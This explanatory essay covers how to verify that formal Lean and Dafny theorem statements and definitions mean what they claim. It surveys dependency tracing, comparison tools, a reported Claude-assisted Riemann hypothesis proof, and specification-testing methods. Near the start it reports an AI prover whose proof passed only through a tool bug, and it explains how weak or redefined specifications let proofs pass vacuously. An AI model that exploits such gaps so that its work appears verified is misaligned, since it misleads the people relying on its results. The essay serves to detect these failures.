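*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an error caused by a tool rather than a definition. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an AI model that writes Lean proofs, attempted a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition. Its proof looked like an ordinary induction and compiled, but a bug in an old version of Lean's interface had let the crucial step through unproved. The command `#print axioms` exposed this by listing `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses for missing proofs. It would not expose a proof that exploits a wrong definition.

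Provers don't always use the gaps available to them. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent based on Claude introduced assumptions about a function before defining it. Applying these assumptions to an arbitrary function could have produced a contradiction, but the agent's proofs did not do this. Human reviewers noticed the problem, and the agent corrected it in the next round.

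Wrong specifications will tend to be overrepresented among those a prover proves, even if it never exploits a gap on purpose. Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that a formal statement with missing content is often weaker than the intended one and therefore easier to prove. As an invented example, suppose 5 percent of a set of specifications are too weak, and a prover proves all of these but only half of the correct ones. Wrong specifications then make up about 9.5 percent of those it proves. The share rises whenever wrong specifications are easier to prove than correct ones.

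People can introduce the same bias. In *After Cheap Discovery*, an essay on software vulnerabilities, Sistany (2026) warns that a company with a failed proof and a release date may weaken the specification until the proof passes. He recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code, but offers no data on how often companies weaken them this way. Doing this in a shared library would be more dangerous, because a team that weakens a definition to meet its own deadline also weakens the guarantees of everyone whose theorems use that definition in their conclusions.

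Sistany also doubts that proof can help with mistakes about which parts of a system to trust. If engineers wrongly treat messages from some component as trustworthy and write this into the specification, they can prove the system correct and leave the mistake in place. He does see one advantage in having to write a specification, because engineers must then state such decisions early.

### Libraries built by machine

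People have usually decided which definitions go into a shared library, but VeriBase (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) makes these decisions automatically. It started with 4,191 programming exercises translated into Lean. An AI agent wrote and verified programs for 3,835 of them, then extracted reusable parts, generalized them and merged those that overlapped. The resulting library contains 1,609 definitions of program code and 3,239 theorems, and cost about $431 to build.

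The library raised the average success rate of AI agents from 63 to 73 percent on three sets of test problems. In one case, an agent solved a problem about overlapping intervals by reusing a function that finds the largest number in a list. The function came from an exercise about chairs in a waiting room. Without the library, the agent ran out of time.

Lean checks that the whole library compiles, and VeriBase rejects missing proofs and new axioms. It also checks that each program still meets its exercise's original specification after the agent has generalized it. These checks catch many programming mistakes, but none compares a definition with its name or with the short description that VeriBase generates for it. Only 918 of the definitions have a theorem that refers to them directly, so about 690 apparently have none.

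A wrong definition is very unlikely to have distorted the test results, because Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the specifications of the test problems. If a library function computed the wrong thing, the agent's proof would normally fail. A wrong definition becomes dangerous when someone uses it to write a new specification. For example, a function that returns the largest number in a list needs a default value for an empty list. If that value is 0, a patient with no recorded doses meets the requirement "the largest recorded dose is at most 5".

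Zhang and colleagues suggest that their automatic libraries are comparable in quality to human-written ones. In the test behind this claim, agents using one AI model solved 81 percent of the problems with an automatic library and 84 percent with the original human-written theorems. But that automatic library contained 811 theorems and no definitions, so the test doesn't show whether VeriBase's definitions are right.

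The paper calls the libraries starting points for "further expert curation", in which experts would refine their interfaces, organization and coverage. It doesn't mention checking whether the definitions mean what their names suggest, or list wrong definitions among its threats to validity. At five minutes per definition, an expert would need about 134 hours to read all 1,609, which would cost far more than building the library did.

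## Finding the definitions a claim rests on

A single theorem usually depends on only a few of VeriBase's 1,609 definitions, so an expert checking one claim doesn't need to read them all. The expert can find the relevant ones by working backwards from the theorem's statement.

### Listing the statement dependencies

Lean stores the statement of a theorem separately from its proof, so a reader can ignore the proof and proceed as follows:

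1. Write down every name and symbol in the statement, including the types of its variables and operations such as + and ≤.
2. Open the definition of each one and add any new names to the list.
3. Stop at primitives of the logic, such as "for all", and at definitions that are already trusted, noting the reason for trusting each.
4. Continue until there are no unopened names. The definitions that were opened and not trusted are the ones to read.

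A theorem that fixes a definition's meaning is a good reason to trust it, and so is a proof that it is equivalent to an independent definition. Inclusion in Mathlib isn't enough, since the fractal manifold was in Mathlib too.

Step 2 follows definitions but not proofs, even when a definition contains a proof. For example, Lean represents a whole number below 5 as a number together with a proof that it is below 5. The reader can skip that proof because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Definitions that occur only in the theorem's own proof, like the faulty "modular form" in the Fermat example, are not put on the list.

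The command `#print axioms` can't replace this list, because it reports only names that someone declared without defining them. It showed nothing for Weber's `goldbach`.

González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a full Lean formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry", which means that no proofs were missing. The formalization used his own definitions of the zeta function and several other objects. Five minutes after the announcement, Michael Rothgang quoted a code comment that described the zeta function as a stub. Rothgang found the weakness by reading a definition, since the absence of `sorry` does not show that definitions are correct.

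### When the text on the screen misleads

A reader also has to make sure that the symbols have their usual meanings. Lean lets users redefine operations, as in this line:

`instance : Pow ℕ ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => 1⟩`

A single line of Lean can redefine exponentiation so that every power of a natural number equals 1. If that line comes before a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ means 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which is easy to prove. The statement still looks correct, and the proof needs no unusual axioms.

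Names can mislead in the same way. Inside `namespace Test`, the name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to `Test.RiemannHypothesis` if the file has defined it, and otherwise to Mathlib's definition. To see what a statement really contains, a reader can import the finished theorem into a new file and print it with the option `pp.all`, which replaces symbols with the full names of the operations behind them. The output is hard to read, but it shows the substitute for ordinary powers.

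### Tools that compare statements

Comparator does this check automatically. Someone first writes a trusted reference file that states the theorem using the official library and omits the proof. Comparator compiles the reference and the untrusted project separately. It then checks that the compiled statements and the definitions they depend on match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Because it compares the compiled versions rather than the text, a project that redefined powers or added a second `RiemannHypothesis` would fail. Anthropic calls comparator the standard validation tool in its account of an earlier result about the zeta function, which its AI model Claude found while trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

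People still have to read the reference, because a wrong definition from Mathlib would be in both the reference and the project, so the two would still match.

### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge published no version for human readers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Lean could confirm the claim written in the file, but not that this claim was the Riemann hypothesis. According to the article, reviewers might need weeks to check the statement and look for gaps or extra assumptions.

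They needed about a day. The theorem used a definition that was already in Mathlib:

`def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2`

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s that is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The table shows the definitions behind the names.

| In the statement | Meaning | Reason to stop |
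|---|---|---|
| ∀, ¬, ∃, = | for all, not, there exists, equals | basic logic |
| `ℕ` | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | generated by 0 and "plus one" |
| `ℂ`, `s.re` | pairs of real numbers; the first of the pair | short definition, apart from the real numbers |
| real numbers | limits of sequences of fractions | Mathlib proves the properties that single them out |
| `1 / 2` | one half, because `s.re` is real | with natural numbers it would be 0 |
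| `riemannZeta` | the zeta function | none yet |

Each of the two exclusions weakens the claim, so the reader has to check that they remove only the intended points. A single wrong letter could have made the theorem vacuous. If n were a complex number instead of a natural number, every s would have the form −2(n + 1), with n = −s/2 − 1, and no s would satisfy the conditions.

Excluding s = 1 is safe because the ordinary zeta function has no value there, and it means readers don't have to work through the delicate computation of Mathlib's default value.

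### What `riemannZeta` unfolds to

The sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … makes sense only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the hypothesis is mainly about points where it isn't. Mathlib therefore uses a construction that goes back to Riemann and works almost everywhere. It reaches this construction through a more general function, the Hurwitz zeta function, but for ζ it amounts to the following:

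1. For positive t, let θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + …
2. Let Λ₀(s) be the integral from 1 to infinity of ½(θ(t) − 1)(t^(s/2) + t^((1−s)/2))/t. It is finite for every s, because θ(t) − 1 shrinks exponentially.
3. Let Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
4. Divide Λ(s) by π^(−s/2)Γ(s/2) to get ζ(s), where Γ is the function that extends the factorial to complex numbers. For s = 0, set ζ(0) = −½ separately.

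Step 4 involves default values. At s = −2, Γ(s/2) is infinite in ordinary mathematics, which makes ζ(−2) equal to 0. Mathlib's Γ returns 0 there instead, and dividing by 0 also gives 0 in Mathlib, so the two default values produce the right answer. At s = 0, the division would again give 0, but the correct value is −½ because Λ is infinite there as well. Without the separate value for s = 0, Mathlib's function would have a zero there, with real part 0, and the formal Riemann hypothesis would be false even if the real one is true.

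A reader who also opened the definition of the integral would have to continue into Mathlib's theory of measure, and the full list would probably contain thousands of names. It is possible to stop much earlier because Loeffler and Stoll and other contributors proved theorems in Mathlib that connect `riemannZeta` with the classical function:

- If the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …
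- In the same region, ζ(s) equals the Euler product, which multiplies 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p. This is how the function is connected with prime numbers.
- ζ is complex-differentiable everywhere except at s = 1.
- ζ satisfies the functional equation, which relates its values at s and 1 − s. In terms of Λ, it is Λ(1 − s) = Λ(s), and one can see it in steps 2 and 3, where exchanging s and 1 − s changes nothing.

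The sum and differentiability are enough to identify the function. If two functions are complex-differentiable everywhere except at one point, and agree when the real part of s is greater than 1, they agree everywhere except possibly at that point. So the two facts form a characterizing theorem, and a reader who accepts it can skip θ, Λ₀ and the integral. The reader still has to check the definitions used in the theorem, such as infinite sums and complex powers, but these are much more familiar. For example, Mathlib's version of the sum starts at n = 0, but the extra term is 0 because 0ˢ is 0 in this region and Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0.

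### Another way to write the same hypothesis

An older Lean version, Gomes and Kontorovich's *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, avoids much of this construction. It uses the function η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + … and states that if the real part of s is between 0 and 1 and η(s) = 0, then the real part of s is ½. DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization* traces the definitions behind this statement from absolute values and Cauchy sequences to the real and complex numbers, then to η and the hypothesis.

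The two versions are equivalent in ordinary mathematics, because η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s))ζ(s) and the factor 1 − 2^(1−s) is never 0 when the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The series for η converges there, so the η version doesn't require extending the function or excluding any points.

But a shorter list of definitions does not automatically make a statement safer. If someone copied this shorter statement and wrote η with Mathlib's usual infinite sum, the sum would be 0 for every s with real part between 0 and 1, as it is for the alternating series for log 2. Every such s would then count as a zero, and s = ¼ would refute the formal statement.

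### What the communities certified

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* divides the certificate into four parts: the hypothesis is stated correctly, the library compiles, its code proves the statement, and the proof is valid in Lean.

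The communities relied on two independent comparison tools to check the code against the statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the theorem matched Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` exactly. This rules out the accidental or deliberate substitution of an easier statement. Whether Mathlib's definition expresses Riemann's conjecture is a human judgement, and the communities separately vouched that it does.

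They also used several proof checkers. According to Mint, two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The theorems established by these formal proofs have their own statement dependencies, including a definition of a correct Lean proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. He confirmed that all the files compile and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also used con-leche's comparison function to match these theorems with five target statements, including the Riemann hypothesis and versions of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. con-leche accepted the whole proof in about three minutes, and nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes. On November 22, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that a full recheck with Lean's standard kernel and an end-to-end check were still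 running. Both concerned the proof and could not affect the statement's meaning.

Sutherland also checked whether the proof yields other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This can test the definition as well as the proof. Jeffrey Lagarias published one such statement in 2002, though Sutherland may not have used it. Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + eᴴ log H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3.

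If someone derived this inequality from Alpöge's theorem in Lean, `riemannZeta` would appear only in the proof, where a wrong definition can't make the result false. A reader would have to check only the definitions used to state the inequality, which are those of divisors, sums, exponentials and logarithms.

### The generalized hypothesis needs its own reading

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the communities' certificate as covering the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's log also covers the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are sums like ζ, but with each term multiplied by a value from a repeating pattern called a Dirichlet character.

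The generalized statement must account for zeros that the classical one doesn't have. The simplest character for the number 2 removes all the even terms from the sum, which gives the function (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s). This function is 0 wherever 2⁻ˢ = 1, for example at s = 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), whose real part is 0 instead of 1/2. A formal statement that excluded only the negative even integers and the point 1, as Mathlib's does for ζ, would therefore be false for this character. A correct version can be restricted to points whose real part is between 0 and 1, or to characters that don't arise from a smaller number in this way. Someone who relies on the generalized theorem has to check how its statement handles these zeros, even if they have already checked the classical one.

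### What has happened since

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines by the end of November. If the shorter version proves the same theorem, readers still have to check the same definitions, even though more than 99 percent of the proof is gone.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on November 22. By early December it had moved the problem to "Active", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided about the prize and that its rules predated AI. Those rules normally require publication in a recognized journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, though the institute's board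 can accept a less strict form of publication. None of the reports describes a dispute about whether Alpöge proved the right statement.

### Does checking definitions only move the work?

DeMillo and Lipton argue that machine-checked proof doesn't remove the need for human checking. Before a machine can prove a conjecture, someone has to translate it into formal definitions, and other people have to check whether the translation is right. They expect this to be hard, because they consider a specification of an open problem a "massive, delicate software artifact" with its own hidden assumptions.

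Their historical example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. Euler pictured solids without holes. For a picture frame the result is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside it is 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded such cases.

The example supports their claim that definitions are difficult, but it doesn't show that a proof checker would have missed the mistake. The word "solid" is in the hypothesis of Euler's formula. A definition that admits picture frames makes the formula false, so a sound checker would have rejected every proof of it. A checker would miss the opposite mistake, a definition of "solid" so narrow that the theorem leaves out solids people care about.

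For the Riemann hypothesis, checking what the statement means takes far less reading than checking the proof. Reading the proof at one line per second, without stopping, would take about 200 days. The statement is one line, and the theorems showing that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function add only a few more. HeadTopics' *167年の難問「リーマン予想」、40日で「証明」 コンピューターに人間の理解追い付かず* also describes the risk of a wrong translation as small here, because many researchers had already worked on the translation together.

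Loeffler, Stoll and others built the definition of the zeta function, and Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the problem at s = 1. They did this before Alpöge's project began in earnest in October 2026 (Loeffler and Stoll's article appeared in July 2025), so nobody could have adjusted the definition to make his proof work. Every later theorem about the zeta function can use the same definition, and readers won't have to check it again.

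The objection is much stronger when a claim needs new definitions. For example, to state that a flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down, one has to define a solution, smoothness, breakdown and how the fluid behaves far away. If someone forgets the last of these and states only that some smooth flow without outside forces satisfies the equations and becomes infinitely fast in finite time, the statement has a trivial proof. The proof has all the fluid moving in the same direction at speed 1/(1 − t), with pressure −x/(1 − t)², where x is the position in that direction. This flow satisfies the equations and becomes infinitely fast at t = 1, but it has infinite energy from the start, which the serious versions of the problem rule out.

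Readers can find such an omission only if they know what the statement should contain. González's project had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its main claim was that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a condition he had formulated himself, so readers had to check several new definitions to learn what he had proved.

DeMillo and Lipton wrote about a much larger set of claims, the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI said that Lean had verified 162 of them. DeMillo and Lipton report that mathematicians have to spend days examining the definitions before they can judge such a proof, though they don't name a manuscript in which this happened. At two days per verified manuscript, it would take 324 days of work to learn what all the theorems mean. Two days is too high an estimate for any manuscript whose statement uses only established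 definitions from Mathlib. It may be too low where the same model wrote both the definitions and the proof, because no earlier user has had a reason to find faults in those definitions.

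## Testing a definition before relying on it

Someone who has found the definitions behind a claim can read them, but a missing condition is easy to overlook. A test can reveal it by comparing the definition with something already known about the concept. The following definition of sorting lacks a condition:

`def IsSortOf (input output : List ℕ) : Prop := output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)`

A specification for a sorting program is wrong if it requires `output` to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the same numbers as `input`, because a program that always returns the empty list meets it. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this mistake as the opening example in *IronSpec*, which presents tools for testing specifications, and write that many newcomers to verification make it.

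The table lists eight tests, ordered roughly from least to most work. The first takes minutes, and the last can be a project of its own.

| Test | Result for the faulty definition | Exposes the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate edge cases | accepts [] as a sorted version of [3] | yes, if someone tries a wrong output |
| Known examples and non-examples | accepts [1, 42, 100] as a sorted version of [1, 6, 7, 2] | yes, with this non-example |
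| Prove expected properties | "both lists have the same length" is false | yes |
| Search by random or exhaustive testing | accepts 35 wrong pairs among 49 small ones | yes |
| Prove that the hypotheses can be met | [2, 1] and [1, 2] meet the definition | no |
| Try to prove the negation | impossible, since correct sorting programs meet it | no |
| Prove equivalence with an independent definition | only one direction has a proof | yes |
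| Prove a characterizing theorem | one of the required properties fails | yes |

Lean would also warn that the definition never uses `input`. But the warning disappears if someone adds the condition that both lists have the same length, and [0, 0, 0, 0] would still count as a sorted version of [1, 6, 7, 2].

### Edge cases and examples

Edge cases are inputs at the limits of a definition, such as 0, the empty list or a list with repeated numbers. If a definition is computable, Lean can immediately evaluate it at these inputs. Trying 0 would have exposed the error in libcrux's specification of decompression, and trying 4 would have exposed the error in `Composite`. Lean can't evaluate many of Mathlib's definitions this way, which is why it took so much work to find the value Mathlib gives ζ(1).

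A test can't expose a wrong definition if the right and wrong definitions agree on the chosen input, as they did for FrodoKEM's smallest parameter set. In the sorting example, the faulty definition accepts every correct output, so checking it against a correct program's output never reveals the gap, and the tester has to supply an incorrect output instead.

Known examples show whether a definition is too restrictive, and non-examples show whether it is too permissive. A good non-example is wrong in only one way. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the faulty definition correctly rejects the unchanged list as an output because 7 comes before 2. It wrongly accepts [1, 42, 100], which is in order but has the wrong contents. A definition that required the output to be both in order and identical to the input would reject the correct answer, [1, 2, 6, 7].

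Goldweber and colleagues recommend writing small proofs about concrete values like these, which a verifier can often complete with little help. If a proof fails, the specification may be wrong, or the verifier may need more hints. To find out which, they advise trying to prove that the specification allows the unwanted case. That proof succeeds for [1, 42, 100], so the specification is wrong.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a well-known case of mathematicians testing their definitions with examples. Its participants used Lean to prove a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, which states that certain groups, written Extⁱ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are all 0. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* reports that the participants joked afterwards that they could have accidentally defined Ext to be always 0, which would have made the theorem trivial.

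In *examples*, Commelin (July 2022) described how he and Adam Topaz looked for ways to show that they had proved what they claimed. Commelin first suggested moving all the relevant definitions into separate folders, but that would quickly have become messy. Topaz proposed a folder of examples instead, and the team wrote it for mathematicians who hardly know Lean.

One example is a standard first exercise about Ext. Roughly, Ext¹(A, B) describes the ways to combine A and B into a larger group. For the group ℤ/n of remainders modulo n, Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n. When n = 2, it has two elements, because two copies of ℤ/2 can be combined in two ways, into ℤ/4 or into the group of pairs of remainders modulo 2. The team proved the general result in Lean, so their Ext is not always 0.

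This exercise is about ordinary groups, but the theorem is about condensed abelian groups, a kind of group designed to work well with topology. If the team's definition had made all condensed abelian groups trivial, the Ext in the theorem would still have been 0. Other files rule this out. They construct a space of infinite sequences and show that the condensed group made from any such space consists of the continuous maps into it. Since the space contains nonzero sequences, its condensed group isn't trivial.

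### Expected properties

In the forum thread that rzeta0 started, Daniel Weber recommended proving many facts about a new definition, because each expected property it proves to have makes it less likely to be wrong. Paulson gives similar advice, and would also prove that certain objects do not meet the definition and attempt some non-trivial constructions with it. Later proofs can then use the results as a library of basic facts.

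Some properties test a definition very little. Under the faulty definition of sorting, one can prove that the first number of a nonempty output is its smallest and that the output stays in order if a number is removed. Both properties concern only the output, so proving them can't reveal that the definition omits the input. Trying to prove that every number occurs equally often in the input and the output would reveal the omission, but anyone who thought of this property would probably have put it into the definition.

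Uniqueness is easier to think of, because sorting a list of numbers has only one correct result. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests for uniqueness automatically in programs written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tool generates a small program that calls a method twice with the same input, and Dafny then tries to prove from the method's specification alone that the results are equal. A proof shows that the specification allows at most one result. The faulty sorting specification fails because one call could return [1, 2, 6, 7] and the other []. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, only one result is possible.

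Checking that a specification allows exactly one result would not catch a specification that requires descending order instead of ascending order, or the error in libcrux's specification of decompression. Some correct specifications also allow several results, such as one that lets a route planner return any of the shortest routes.

### Searching for wrong results that pass

For small inputs, a computer can test a definition on every possible pair of input and output. There are seven lists of at most two numbers when each number is 0 or 1, which makes 49 pairs. Six of the seven lists are in order, so the faulty definition accepts 7 × 6 = 42 pairs. Only seven pairs are correct, one for each input, so 35 of the accepted pairs are wrong.

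For larger inputs, testers can use property-based testing, which checks a property on many generated inputs. Sergey reports in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* that this method flagged missing requirements in about 10 percent of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks.

Random outputs would be a poor test of a definition of sorting. Ten different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being in ascending order, so even the faulty definition would reject almost all such outputs. Mutation testing uses more plausible mistakes. It makes small changes to a correct program and checks whether the changed program, called a mutant, still meets the specification.

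*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a program that returns the elements two arrays have in common. If someone deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list but still passes verification. The specification requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require the program to return every common element.

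A mutation-testing tool for Dafny makes 40 kinds of change to programs, and it was tested on 794 of them. A manual review of 284 mutants (changed programs) that still passed verification found five specifications that were too weak, a small yield for a lot of work. Each passing mutant needs a closer look because the change may make no difference to what the program does.

DafnyCert removes much of this work by running the original program and the mutant on the same inputs. If both meet the specification but return different results, the specification allows more than one result. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, it correctly returns 462. A mutant that always returned 0 also met the specification, which required only that the result not be negative. This specification had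 been labelled strong in its benchmark, a label meant for specifications that capture the intended behaviour.

Silva and colleagues classified the specifications of 3,910 methods, 3,570 of them automatically, and proved that 587 allow exactly one result and 3,323 allow several. The latter are 85 percent of the total, but this isn't the rate of faulty specifications in practice, because the larger of the two benchmarks had asked an AI model for both a strong and a weak specification of each problem. The labelling errors are more informative. Among that benchmark's single-method files, 70.2 percent of the specifications labelled strong allowed several results. People had labelled the 218 methods in the other benchmark, and 20 of their labels disagreed with the proofs. In 19 of these cases, they had labelled a specification strong although it allowed several results.

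IronSpec changes the specification instead of the program, making it stricter and checking whether the program still meets it. If a correct sorting program still passes after someone adds "the output contains the same numbers as the input", the original specification may have left this out by mistake. A person has to decide whether it was a mistake, since specifications often leave some freedom on purpose. Using all of IronSpec's methods, Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors in the specifications of six verified systems, including an Amazon encryption library. Amaral and colleagues attribute only two of the faults that IronSpec detected to changing specifications, so its other tests probably found most of the ten.

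### Checking that the hypotheses can be met

Proving that at least one object meets a theorem's hypotheses shows that the theorem is not vacuous. This check would have exposed the impossible condition in CombiBench, but not the faulty definition of sorting, because definitions that are too permissive are easy to satisfy.

Hardware engineers have automated this kind of test. Suppose a specification requires every request to receive an acknowledgement within ten seconds. A design that never sends a request meets this requirement without acknowledging anything. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes how to detect this by checking whether "no request ever occurs" is also true.

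*Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2001 and publishing an efficient way to detect it, and says commercial verification tools now routinely include such a check. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues as writing that about 20 percent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure comes from their own experience with hardware, so it may not apply to mathematical definitions or to later stages of a project.

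Vacuous specifications can also get into finished software. Goldweber and colleagues mention a smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain, that was already in use when Notional Finance found a flaw in it in January 2022. The flaw let someone spend the same money twice. The contract had been verified, but part of its specification was vacuous.

DafnyCert checks for contradictory hypotheses by adding `assert false` at the end of its proof. If Dafny can prove this, the hypotheses contradict each other, but a failure doesn't show that they are consistent, because Dafny doesn't find every proof. An example that meets the hypotheses is better evidence of consistency, but it should be a typical one, unlike the constant functions that satisfy the definition of continuity with swapped quantifiers.

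### Trying to prove the opposite

A proof that nothing can meet a specification can reveal why. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for such proofs in *Vero*, a benchmark in which agents write programs and prove in Lean that the programs meet given specifications. It contains 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, translated from other languages or written for existing Python code.

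The specifications in Vero are statements about an arbitrary implementation, so Lean can also express that an implementation fails to meet them. While preparing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof of any of these claims:

- The reference implementation does not meet a specification.
- No implementation can meet a specification.
- Several specifications contradict each other, although each can be met separately.

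In a project about bitmasks, which are sequences of zeros and ones, the reference implementation failed a specification. Under three specifications, the result of combining two bitmasks had to be as long as the first. But the implementation stops at the end of the shorter bitmask, so combining 1011 with 11 gives two bits instead of four. Ye and colleagues added the condition that both bitmasks have the same length.

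In a project about storing data under keys, three specifications were impossible to meet because they had to hold for every method of comparing keys. One stated that a strictly increasing list contains no duplicates. An agent disproved it with a comparison that gives the same answer for every pair. If that answer is "less than", for example, the list 5, 5 counts as strictly increasing. Ye and colleagues now require the comparison to obey the usual laws.

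The contradictory specifications were about Base64, which writes binary data as text and uses "=" as padding. One specification required the program to recognize "=" as padding. The other required it to reject all characters between "9" and "A" in the standard character code, which include "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict. After an agent unfolded both specifications, the contradiction took one line to prove.

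Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 projects, as well as 6 groups of specifications that contradict each other. Of the 38 defects, 18 were wrongly translated definitions or behaviour, 17 were missing conditions, 2 were faults in the reference implementation, and 1 was a direct conflict between specifications. One project accounted for 16 of the defects, so they were not all independent. The figures exclude projects that Ye and colleagues audited but did not release because their quality was too low.

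A repaired specification can also be wrong. Four other specifications for bitmasks failed when the number of ones was too large to fit in 64 bits. Ye and colleagues first tried to fix this by comparing the counts as natural numbers, but a second AI agent showed that the repaired version was also false for extremely long bitmasks. After the final repair, they proved that the reference implementation meets all seven corrected specifications.

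Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would suggest a total of about 40 (33 × 30 / 25), with about two still to be found. But both probably found the easiest defects, so the real total could be higher. Even that total would include only defects that someone can prove by one of the three routes.

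The audit would not detect the faulty definition of sorting, because a correct sorting program meets it and so there is nothing to disprove. It would detect the overly strict version that requires the output to be both in order and identical to the input, because no program can do this for [2, 1]. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot ensure specifications are complete or have the right meaning, and they reviewed all the specifications by hand.

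Vero also contains specifications that permit impractical programs. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference implementation uses an efficient algorithm of 409 lines, but three of the four AI configurations wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it meets all 19 specifications. With 20 jobs, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments. The specifications don't limit running time, and Ye and colleagues point out that adding a limit would require a formal model of running time, which the original projects lack.

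### Comparing with an independent definition

A second definition can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test. For sorting, one could write a program `insertionSort`, which inserts the numbers one at a time into the right place, and try to prove:

`IsSortOf input output ↔ output = insertionSort input`

The proof from right to left succeeds because the program's output is always in order. The proof from left to right fails because `IsSortOf` also accepts the empty list. Failure in this direction shows that the definition is too permissive.

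The Liquid Tensor team made such comparisons for the more complicated objects in their theorem. They had built their spaces of measures from finite sets, so they also defined these spaces using continuous linear maps and proved that the two versions match. They also proved that their abstract condition for a condensed abelian group is equivalent to a concrete one about gluing compatible pieces of data.

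An equivalence proof can't detect a mistake that is in both definitions. A shared mistake is more likely if the same person or AI model wrote both, or if one author used the other's definition as a guide.

### Proving a characterizing theorem

Mathlib has a characterizing theorem for the zeta function, and the Liquid Tensor team included one for the real numbers. Their theorem first shows that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field, so one can add, multiply, divide and compare them as usual, and that every nonempty set of them with an upper bound has a least upper bound. It then shows that any other system with these properties matches the real numbers in exactly one way.

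The team proved a similar theorem for Ext, characterizing it as a universal δ-functor. This is much stronger evidence for the definition of Ext than the exercise about ℤ/n, because it covers all the Ext groups instead of one family of examples. But Mathlib had no definition of a δ-functor at the time, so the team wrote their own, and anyone who relies on the theorem has to check that definition as well.

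For sorting lists of numbers, three properties are enough:

1. Every input has at least one accepted output.
2. Every accepted output is in ascending order.
3. Every number occurs equally often in the input and in an accepted output.

Only one list satisfies the second and third properties for a given input, and the first ensures that the definition accepts that list. So any definition with all three properties accepts exactly the correct outputs. `IsSortOf` has the first two but not the third.

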